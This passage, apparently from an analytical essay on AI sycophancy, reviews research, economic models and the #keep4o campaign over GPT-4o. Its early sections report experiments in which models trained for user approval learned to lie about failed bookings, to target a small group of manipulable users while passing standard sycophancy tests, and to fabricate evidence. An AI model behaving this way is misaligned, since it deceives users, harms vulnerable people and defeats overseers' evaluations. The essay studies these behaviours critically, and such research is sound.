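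The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, and misleading sales pitches and populism rose by just under a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The increase in exaggeration was more consistent across audiences than the increase in invented facts.

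None of these messages flattered the reader, so the experiment does not test whether people like flattery. It does support the third premise, that pursuing an audience's choices can introduce dishonesty nobody asked for. It also illustrates, on a small scale, the premise about rivals, since the version that had not trained on the audience lost ground in most of the contests.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

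*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used feedback closer to a chatbot's thumbs-up button. The main model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, another model judged which conversations those users would like or dislike, and the researchers trained the Llama model toward the liked ones. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

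The researchers trained models in four settings. In one resembling therapy, users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user still wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. When users were unsure whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the dangers. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, including in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

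At first, Williams and colleagues had every simulated user reward bad behavior, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So they made most of the therapy users prefer sound advice and left only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up only to good advice and two only to encouragement. A model that advises everyone well gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart and responds accordingly gets 100. Training for approval therefore rewards telling them apart, even though almost all users want honesty. This considerably strengthens the argument from demand, because the average user no longer has to want flattery, as long as a small group does and the model can recognize them.

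In the experiment, the model recognized these users from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint of gullibility. Commercial assistants may find similar clues in the current conversation or in their memory of earlier ones. Meta's program for predicting hearts, for instance, used up to ten turns of conversation to score an answer.

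Targeting of this kind is hard to detect because a model can seriously manipulate a few people and still have a low average score for sycophancy. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips.

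### The objection that the people were simulated

Language models simulated the audience in both experiments, and a simulated customer may reward things that no real customer would. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. Real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the pitches sell, but so few contained a falsehood that it is weak evidence that people reward false ones. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can look things up, might punish fabrication.

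Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones, which is plausible. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment where real evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing evaluators that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks.

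That support has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. Carroll had co-led the study by Williams and colleagues, so he was criticizing evidence that favored his own work. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, and the model that scored the replies was not given the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the original settings and none of the human judging, and Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design. Chandna and colleagues still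 accept that optimizing for user feedback has led products already on the market to mislead people.

A later experiment by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence, which let it argue honestly, and anything it added counted as a fabrication. It was trained only to raise a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt and to format its output correctly. With a skeptical juror, training raised fabrications from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had never trained on.

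Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but training rewarded them no differently from fabrication. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie, since the models became worse during training at recognizing their own fabrications as false. This is close to the unintended drift that the argument describes, although the juror was again a language model.

Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. Telling the models which methods to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Subtracting points for each dishonest or coercive method had a more lasting effect. In the smaller model, this penalty cut the use of those methods by 57%. The shift in the juror's belief still grew by 27%, compared with roughly 75% when training rewarded persuasion alone. A company that added such a penalty would give up some persuasive power that its rivals could keep.

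## The view that competition keeps flattery in check

Rivals can also win users by flattering less. On this view, when a company's model flatters too much, users get irritated, stop trusting it or ignore what it says, and then switch to a competitor. Flattery is also very easy to supply. Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot far more sycophantic by adding one instruction to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. If users wanted ever more flattery, any company could quickly provide it, yet all 54 commercial models in the comparison were less sycophantic than that version.

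### A preferred level of agreeableness

On this view, users' satisfaction follows an upside-down U as an assistant becomes more agreeable. Hardly anyone likes an assistant that disputes everything, including what the user gets right. Satisfaction rises as the assistant becomes more supportive, peaks at the level of agreeableness users prefer, and falls once the praise starts to seem false or useless. Competition therefore pulls models toward the peak from both sides, because a company gains users by making an overly critical assistant agree more or an overly agreeable one agree less.

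Conlon and Schwardmann call the peak a "bliss point". They suggest that current models may already be close to it, since their participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one.

The level of agreement at which user satisfaction peaks matters as much as whether there is a peak. Suppose an honest assistant would agree with 50 of every 100 claims a user makes, but users are happiest with one that agrees with 70. Competition would bring a model that agrees with 90 claims down to 70, but it would also push the honest model up to 70. Both would then endorse at least 20 claims they should dispute.

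The evidence is better for the left side of the curve than for the right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* describes two studies in which 398 people each used one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the ordinary, mildly sycophantic and very sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the very sycophantic version was right 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. The participants' ratings look more like a slope leading up to a plateau than an upside-down U. If there is a plateau, users push honest models toward agreement but don't push very sycophantic ones back toward honesty. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, the studies could have missed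 a modest dip on the right.

The experiment in which 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic assistant is harder to reconcile with the idea that most people prefer a moderate amount of agreement. One of the other two assistants was neutral, and it should have been the most popular if that idea were right. However, the conversations were short, so people had little time to tire of the flattery.

Fawning may put users off more than uncritical agreement does. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people to read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and then rate the chatbot. In two samples of almost 300 people, those who saw more fawning, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please, trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and were less inclined to use it. Uncritical agreement, or supporting the user's view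 without questioning anything, had almost no correlation with trust or willingness to use the chatbot. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) similarly reports that a chatbot that adapted to people's opinions gained their trust when its tone was neutral but lost it when it constantly complimented them.

So the curve may turn down only for flattery that people notice. In the bakery example, competition would then remove "What a brave step!" but keep "Correct, $12,000 a month."

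### Reputation, and whether users find out

An adviser caught flattering loses credibility, and a company that sells advice depends on being believed. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models this problem in the news business, with an outlet that wants people to think it is well informed and an audience that wants only the truth.

An outlet reports which of two things is true, for example whether a new tax raised or lowered employment. Some outlets always know the answer. Ordinary outlets have evidence that is right most of the time, and the audience can't tell which kind an outlet is. A reader who already thinks the tax probably raised employment expects ordinary outlets to contradict her more often than outlets that always know the answer. It is therefore rational for her to think less of an outlet that contradicts her.

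Suppose she is 70% sure that the tax raised employment, and an ordinary outlet's evidence is right 80% of the time. From her point of view, a fully informed outlet has a 70% chance of reporting "raised". An honest ordinary outlet has a chance of only

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

If the reader will never learn the truth, the ordinary outlet protects its reputation by reporting "raised" 70% of the time. Its evidence points to "lowered" in 38 of every 100 cases, but to seem accurate it reports "raised" in 8 of those 38 (about 21%), which makes its reports less accurate.

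In this model, outlets slant their reports less when the truth is more likely to come out later, because a false report would then expose them. Above a certain likelihood, they don't slant at all. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expected little bias in weather and sports forecasts and more in reports on foreign wars or tax policy. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Between 1994 and 2000, sports editors at the New York Times showed no overall favoritism toward New York's football teams in their predictions, although many of their readers would have enjoyed it. Competition also reduces slant because rivals can expose a false report, and with enough separately owned rivals the slant disappears.

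This is a good reason to expect honesty where users soon discover errors, as they do when code fails to run. Where they discover errors late or never, the same reasoning leads us to expect flattery. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she wronged her husband may never learn whether its answer was right. The bakery's accounts will eventually show that the $12,000 was wrong, but that could take months, and its owner may blame the rent rather than the chatbot. Until users find out, agreement can earn trust. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* rated the sycophantic model as more capable and having more integrity.

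Rival chatbots are also a weaker check than rival newspapers. In the model, competing outlets know the truth by the time they report. A second chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on, and it too has an incentive to agree with her. Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that an outlet with equal numbers of readers on both sides of a question has to report honestly, because any slant that improves its reputation with one half damages it with the other. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, so it can agree with both sides and neither will notice unless they compare answers. People did compare them in April 2025, when they posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery, but most conversations stay private.

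### If people enjoy agreement for its own sake

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, reached a gloomier conclusion by assuming that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. In their model, a reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is

u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P.

Here u is the basic value of reading the news, s is the slant, n is the news as the paper reports it, b is what the reader believes and P is the price. The constant c measures how much she dislikes slant, and k how much she dislikes contradiction. If the true data are d, the report that pleases her most is a weighted average of belief and data:

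n = (k·b + c·d) / (k + c).

If a reader believes unemployment is 8%, the data show 6%, and c and k are equal, her ideal story gives the impression that it is 7%. Her preference peaks at this level of slant, as in the upside-down U, even though it is one percentage point away from the truth. When a second newspaper enters a market where everyone shares the same belief, the price falls, but both papers slant exactly as much as the monopolist did.

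When readers' beliefs are divided, competition makes slant worse. If beliefs run from −1 to 1, two competing newspapers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers' beliefs. Being far apart lets them charge more, since fewer readers will switch over a small difference in price. A conscientious reader who buys both can still recover the facts, because each newspaper prints what the other leaves out.

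Not all of this applies to chatbots. Competition over price is what pushes outlets to slant beyond the views of their most extreme readers, and many people use chatbots for free. But the chatbot market can split much further, down to single users, because an assistant can adapt to each one. Comparing sources, as the conscientious reader does, then fails because two assistants that both lean toward her views will leave out the same facts.

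The two models differ on competition because they differ on why people reward agreement. If users mistake agreement for accuracy, independent rivals and later evidence should reduce flattery. If users enjoy agreement, rivals will mostly sell it at lower prices. Each model has some support. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more evenly before the 2000 election in cities with more competition. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the people who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that many of them were not confusing agreement with quality.

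### Learning to discount praise

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may discount a chatbot's praise, just as employers discount A's from a university that they know gives them to nearly everyone. If so, sycophantic language need not distort what users do. Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one possible reason why their sycophantic chatbot did not push people further toward their first inclinations.

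Suppose a user thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad, and the chatbot praises every good plan and 60% of bad ones. If she knows this, praise should raise her confidence from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%. If she wrongly believes that it praises only 10% of bad plans, her confidence will rise to 91%. If it praises everything and she knows it, her confidence should stay at 50%. Discounting the praise can therefore prevent false confidence, but only if she has a fair idea of how much the chatbot flatters, and it doesn't help her find out whether the plan is good.

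Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested whether a perfect reasoner could discount flattery well enough. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In one example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are safe in the simulation, but she starts out giving that a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

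1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so and a 30% chance of saying that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With a fixed probability, the chatbot answers sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
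4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

If early evidence happens to be misleading, a user voices a false opinion more often, the chatbot supports it more often, and her belief in it grows, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

A naive user, who thinks the chatbot is always impartial, multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for each piece of evidence. Twelve more pieces for "dangerous" than for "safe" take her from 50% to just over 99% certainty that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers counted 99% certainty as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no naive users spiraled with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic.

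Informed users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how often as they talk to it. They spiraled much less than naive users at every level of sycophancy, so discounting the chatbot's answers helps. But when 10–50% of its answers were sycophantic, they still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Their risk fell once the rate reached 60%, because such frequent agreement is easy to detect. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence protected naive users but made sycophancy more effective against informed ones, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to spot than fabrications.

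This counts against the view that competition protects users. If users punish blatant flattery but tolerate a moderate amount, competition will favor moderate flattery, which the informed user found hardest to correct for.

The simulated user, however, never asks a doctor or reads anything else, and outside evidence would often correct her. Spirals were also uncommon among informed users. Chandra and colleagues worry mainly because even a slight increase in risk affects many people when a product has a billion users.

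Real people seem to discount flattery only partly. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect on people's choices almost disappeared, which would not have happened if people had fully allowed for the extra flattery. Chandra and colleagues also mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiraling into delusion.

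Sycophancy doesn't always involve praise that users could discount. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 while a chatbot supplied further examples. The rule was any three even numbers. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has learned nothing, but will probably feel surer. Of the people who got random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. Nobody had warned the participants, and a warning might have helped.

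Discounting rewards an honest company only if users also discount each company's praise separately. If they assume all chatbots flatter, they will discount an honest assistant's praise too, and its criticism will seem harsher than it is. A university that grades strictly has the same problem when its graduates apply for jobs with B's and the other applicants have A's.

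## The view that users are entitled to the warmth they choose

Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o reject the assumption, shared by both previous views, that a taste for agreeable answers is a problem. In their view, adults may decide what company they keep, warmth is part of what makes an assistant good, and outsiders who have never needed this kind of support mistake that warmth for flattery. They also think a company harms people when it encourages them to rely on a model and then removes it.

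### The case the #keep4o campaign made

One user whom Lai quotes wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child really wants. Both were appealing to the ordinary idea that adults can choose friends who indulge them without having to prove that it does them good. A phone company that blocked calls to an overindulgent friend would be overstepping, even if the friend gave bad advice.

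The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), which appeared three days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, calls the model a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people deal with a world that is often hard for them to navigate. Its testimonials include a doctoral candidate who credits the model with a successful thesis defense and a musician who began writing again after an accident disabled an arm. Lai quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called the model's sudden loss a huge blow. Others wrote that it calmed them when they were depressed.

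The campaigners also surveyed 604 people. Three quarters said that GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people, and 1% said that their social lives had got worse. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said that their therapists approved and none reported disapproval. These answers show that some people feel they benefit a great deal, but people who had bad experiences with GPT-4o probably had little reason to answer a survey by its supporters. In their press release, the campaigners also overstate Lai's study by claiming that it established a "neurological" form of bereavement, when Lai analyzed the wording of posts. The campaign's most striking figure, that 51.6% of posts with strongly coercive language made rights-based demands, comes from 31 posts.

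The complaint that outsiders mistake support for flattery is more persuasive. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a mental health worker on Reddit distinguishes telling people that they are wonderful from telling them that it took courage to seek help. Other Reddit users said that validating answers had helped them recognize abuse or get through an autistic meltdown. One invoked "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. Such answers need not be sycophantic, because a frightened person may be best served by comfort before any correction. But a therapist can accept a client and still doubt her plans, so this defense of GPT-4o's supportive answers to people in distress doesn't extend to the model's praise for a user who claimed to be a prophet.

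The campaign's argument about broken promises doesn't depend on whether the warmth was good for anyone. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a demonstration of an empathic, conversational assistant, and Altman posted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI assistant. According to the #keep4o movement, Altman answered "Yes" in October 2025 when a user asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting, and a spokesperson said in November that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The movement says that thousands of people renewed subscriptions because of these assurances. It accuses OpenAI of planning the removal all along, but its timeline shows only that the assurances didn't last. Even without deceit, a company that encourages people to rely on its product has some duty to give them time to adjust. That duty might require longer notice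 or help moving to another model, which is less than keeping the model forever.

These concerns were common among campaigners. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the roughly 22,900 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could count toward two categories. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Wu hasn't finished checking how reliable the classification is, so small differences mean little.

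### OpenAI's own appeal to adult freedom

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he framed this as an effort to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the way society handles R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) quotes him explaining that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom.

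Altman also set limits. *'We Are Not The Elected Moral Police Of The World'* (Kanchwala, 2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that minors "need significant protection". *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (Storyboard18, 2025) reports that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently". The campaigners wanted more than Altman's offer to adults of fewer restrictions on what ChatGPT may write. They wanted a particular model to stay available and to answer them without interference.

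### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known experimental support for companion chatbots. In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
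| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. But each group had only 32 to 58 people, too few to rule out a modest difference, and a stranger is a low standard for companionship. People also felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had predicted, so some who would benefit may never try one.

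A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, is more informative about warmth. It compared three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions: a caring companion, a general assistant told not to respond emotionally, and a basic tool for sums, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the tool. Users felt much more heard by the companion, and feeling heard statistically explained more of the companion's advantage than users' ratings of its performance did. The caring manner seems to have relieved loneliness, at least in the short term.

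De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness dropped by about six points on average during each conversation. It also declined from day to day, but no faster than in a control group that only answered the survey. The experiment is therefore good evidence of repeated short-term relief but weak evidence that the relief accumulates.

### Studies that lasted weeks

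Some benefits do last. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the app's users had more positive feelings, a slightly greater sense of belonging and a slightly larger drop in loneliness, but no significant improvement in depression or anxiety. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company behind the app, and comparison with a waiting list can't show whether a different activity would have worked as well. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup still had a small advantage a month later, when distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the treatment group and 7.3 in the control group.

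Both products differ from a companion that mainly affirms. Flourish encourages users to do things with other people, and the breakup chatbot questions some of their beliefs. This fits the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, which finds stronger evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots than for open-ended companions.

The results for supportive chat alone are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 new students to text a fellow student, chat with a caring bot called Sam or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those texting a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Sam did improve students' moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners.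 UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) suggests that students also needed a chance to care for someone else. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the human pairs had briefly met in person (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026).

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested warmth more directly. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it showed personality, simulated emotion and interest in a bond. 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more and felt better right after talking to them, but both advantages shrank over the month. The relationship-seeking versions made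 no measurable difference to emotional or social health compared with the colder ones, and the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit.

A French experiment with 12,365 adults found signs of harm from personal conversations with chatbots. Half the participants had these conversations for 28 days, and the rest carried on as normal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and spending less time with friends and family than the control group.

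Supporters of companion chatbots can fairly reply that these experiments told people to chat and that many participants had other company, so the averages may hide benefits for isolated people who seek a chatbot out. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, thinks companions could help isolated older adults, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But when *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 people in total, the result was compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm. Choice itself may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on a four-week trial with ChatGPT, found an advantage only for people who chose such support.

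Studying people who already use companions avoids the problem of assigned use but makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The chatbot may have displaced that contact, or people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using it.

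### When the product creates the attachment

People's desire for a chatbot is weaker evidence that it serves them if the chatbot created that desire. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models increased people's distress at parting and their desire for future AI companionship, even as people enjoyed the models less. Among participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, one more will follow this pattern. The ChatGPT trial also supports this point, since according to its title, emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

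Defenders can answer that every friendship makes people want more time together. People miss their friends because they have spent time with them, and nobody calls those feelings fake. This is a good reason to take the users' grief seriously. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, compares their grief to that of losing a friend and a source of support. But the sense of being understood usually grows in a healthy friendship, whereas it declined in the experiment. The campaigners themselves argue that OpenAI deliberately built and marketed GPT-4o to create a bond. If they are right, OpenAI owes them more consideration, but their attachment is also weaker evidence of the model's value.

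### Minors and people in crisis

The argument from adult choice doesn't cover children. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The argument also doesn't fully cover adults in a crisis that temporarily impairs their judgment. Most defenders of adult freedom, including Altman, accept such exceptions, but a company can apply them only if it can identify the users they cover.

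A crisis detector will make many mistakes. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a crisis, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 that involve a crisis and 495 that don't, so about 85% of its interruptions would be mistaken. Users may find these interruptions disruptive. In the campaign's survey, 79% of the people using GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that rerouting made it harder or impossible to use, and some avoided it during crises because of the interventions. The movement wants a "Safety Waiver", which would presumably let adults opt out. This would respect a decision someone made while well, but it would also remove the protection when that person's judgment was worst.

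### Costs to other people

A user's freedom to choose warmth is also a weaker defense when that warmth can harm someone else. One Reddit user described people who drift away from friends who are trying to help them, because ChatGPT keeps telling them that the friends are the problem. The French participants' friends and families saw less of them. In the bakery example, the husband shares the financial risk but has no say in how the chatbot answers his wife.

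Human friends take sides too, and society doesn't forbid that. It would be excessive to ban a warm assistant because some users will neglect their relatives. But the husband's interests give a company a reason to have its assistant mention them, which it can do without becoming cold. If a study with a comparison group confirmed the campaigners' report of increased human contact, that would be a strong answer to this objection.

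### Being free to choose and choosing well

People may be entitled to choose a companion that does nothing for their long-term well-being, just as they may spend every evening watching television. The disappointing results from Britain and France don't refute that claim. But the French participants enjoyed conversations that apparently left them lonelier, which is evidence against the further claim that people's choices show what is good for them. Choices can also understate benefits when people expect too little relief, as De Freitas's participants did. Sometimes people do choose what benefits them. After the UBC study ended, the students who had texted another person were the most likely to keep going.

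Freedom to choose also requires knowing what one is choosing. Someone who picks a friendly assistant has agreed to encouragement, but not to being told falsely that her revenue is profit. Her choice also stops being hers alone once a developer trains a shared model on her thumbs-up ratings, because they then change the answers given to people who would rather be corrected.

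## Do users prefer flattering answers? Ratings and experiments

The earliest evidence that people reward agreement came from preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They labeled each answer's features, estimated which ones predicted the choice, and found that people tended to pick answers that matched the user's beliefs. When they optimized Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly for high scores from a model trained on preference data, some kinds of sycophancy increased.

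These results supported the idea that human feedback teaches models to agree, which became a common explanation of sycophancy. But users are often right, and it is good judgment to prefer an answer that confirms a correct claim.

### Whether people choose agreement they shouldn't get

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), a team at Meta tested that explanation by checking whether the agreement people chose was appropriate. The team used a language model to list the user's claims in each conversation and classify them, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. The model then scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). If an answer didn't challenge a claim that warranted a challenge, the model flagged it as inappropriate agreement.

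One of the paper's examples is a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant wants to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A good answer can agree that the anger is justified, but should also point out that reviews from several accounts are fake.

The team compared three datasets:

- **HH-RLHF** contains choices by crowdworkers, whom Anthropic asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves.
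- **Chatbot Arena** contains votes by members of the public on pairs of answers, which usually come from two different models.
- **Community Alignment** contains choices among four answers by people in five countries. Its purpose is to study differences in values, and several of its creators also worked on the Meta study.

The main measure is how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The table gives this gap for all claims and for some kinds of claim.

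| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People favored the more agreeable answer overall, but ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and some of the preference came from claims that deserved agreement. The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points, a wider margin than for valid facts, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favored the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 15 points. The difference between the two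 datasets is probably real, but the true Community Alignment figure could easily be zero.

Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement less when users had invited criticism. The gap in favor of agreement was 17.2 points for unverifiable claims from users who seemed defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 5.3 points for users who had invited criticism. When those who had invited criticism made invalid claims, voters slightly preferred being challenged, by 3.5 points.

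### Wrongful agreement and wrongful contradiction

People's preference for agreement is weaker when the grading model labeled that agreement inappropriate. In most pairs, the model gave both answers the same label. When it labeled only one answer as inappropriate agreement, people chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

People reacted more strongly to the opposite mistake, wrongly challenging the user, especially in Chatbot Arena. When only one answer did this, people chose it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. This could make models more sycophantic in training, even if people rewarded sycophancy itself only a little. A model often can't tell whether the user is right, so the simplest way for it to avoid wrongly contradicting people is to contradict them less.

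Training can also magnify a weak preference. Under the usual formula for converting choices into rewards, an answer that people choose 55% of the time gets a reward about 0.21 points higher than its rival. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, this difference multiplies the odds of giving that answer by e^(0.21β), where β is how strongly the training favors high-reward answers. A model that initially agreed with half of users' mistakes would agree with 55% of them at β = 1 and 74% at β = 5. Other reward signals could cancel this effect. Meta's researchers studied people's choices without training a model on them, so their results don't show how much this weak preference would affect a trained model.

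### Why the answer depends on who is asked

The three groups saw different conversations. About 92% of the conversations in HH-RLHF included factual claims and 13% included moral ones. In Community Alignment, 30% included moral claims and 37% included claims about the user's own character or abilities. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement.

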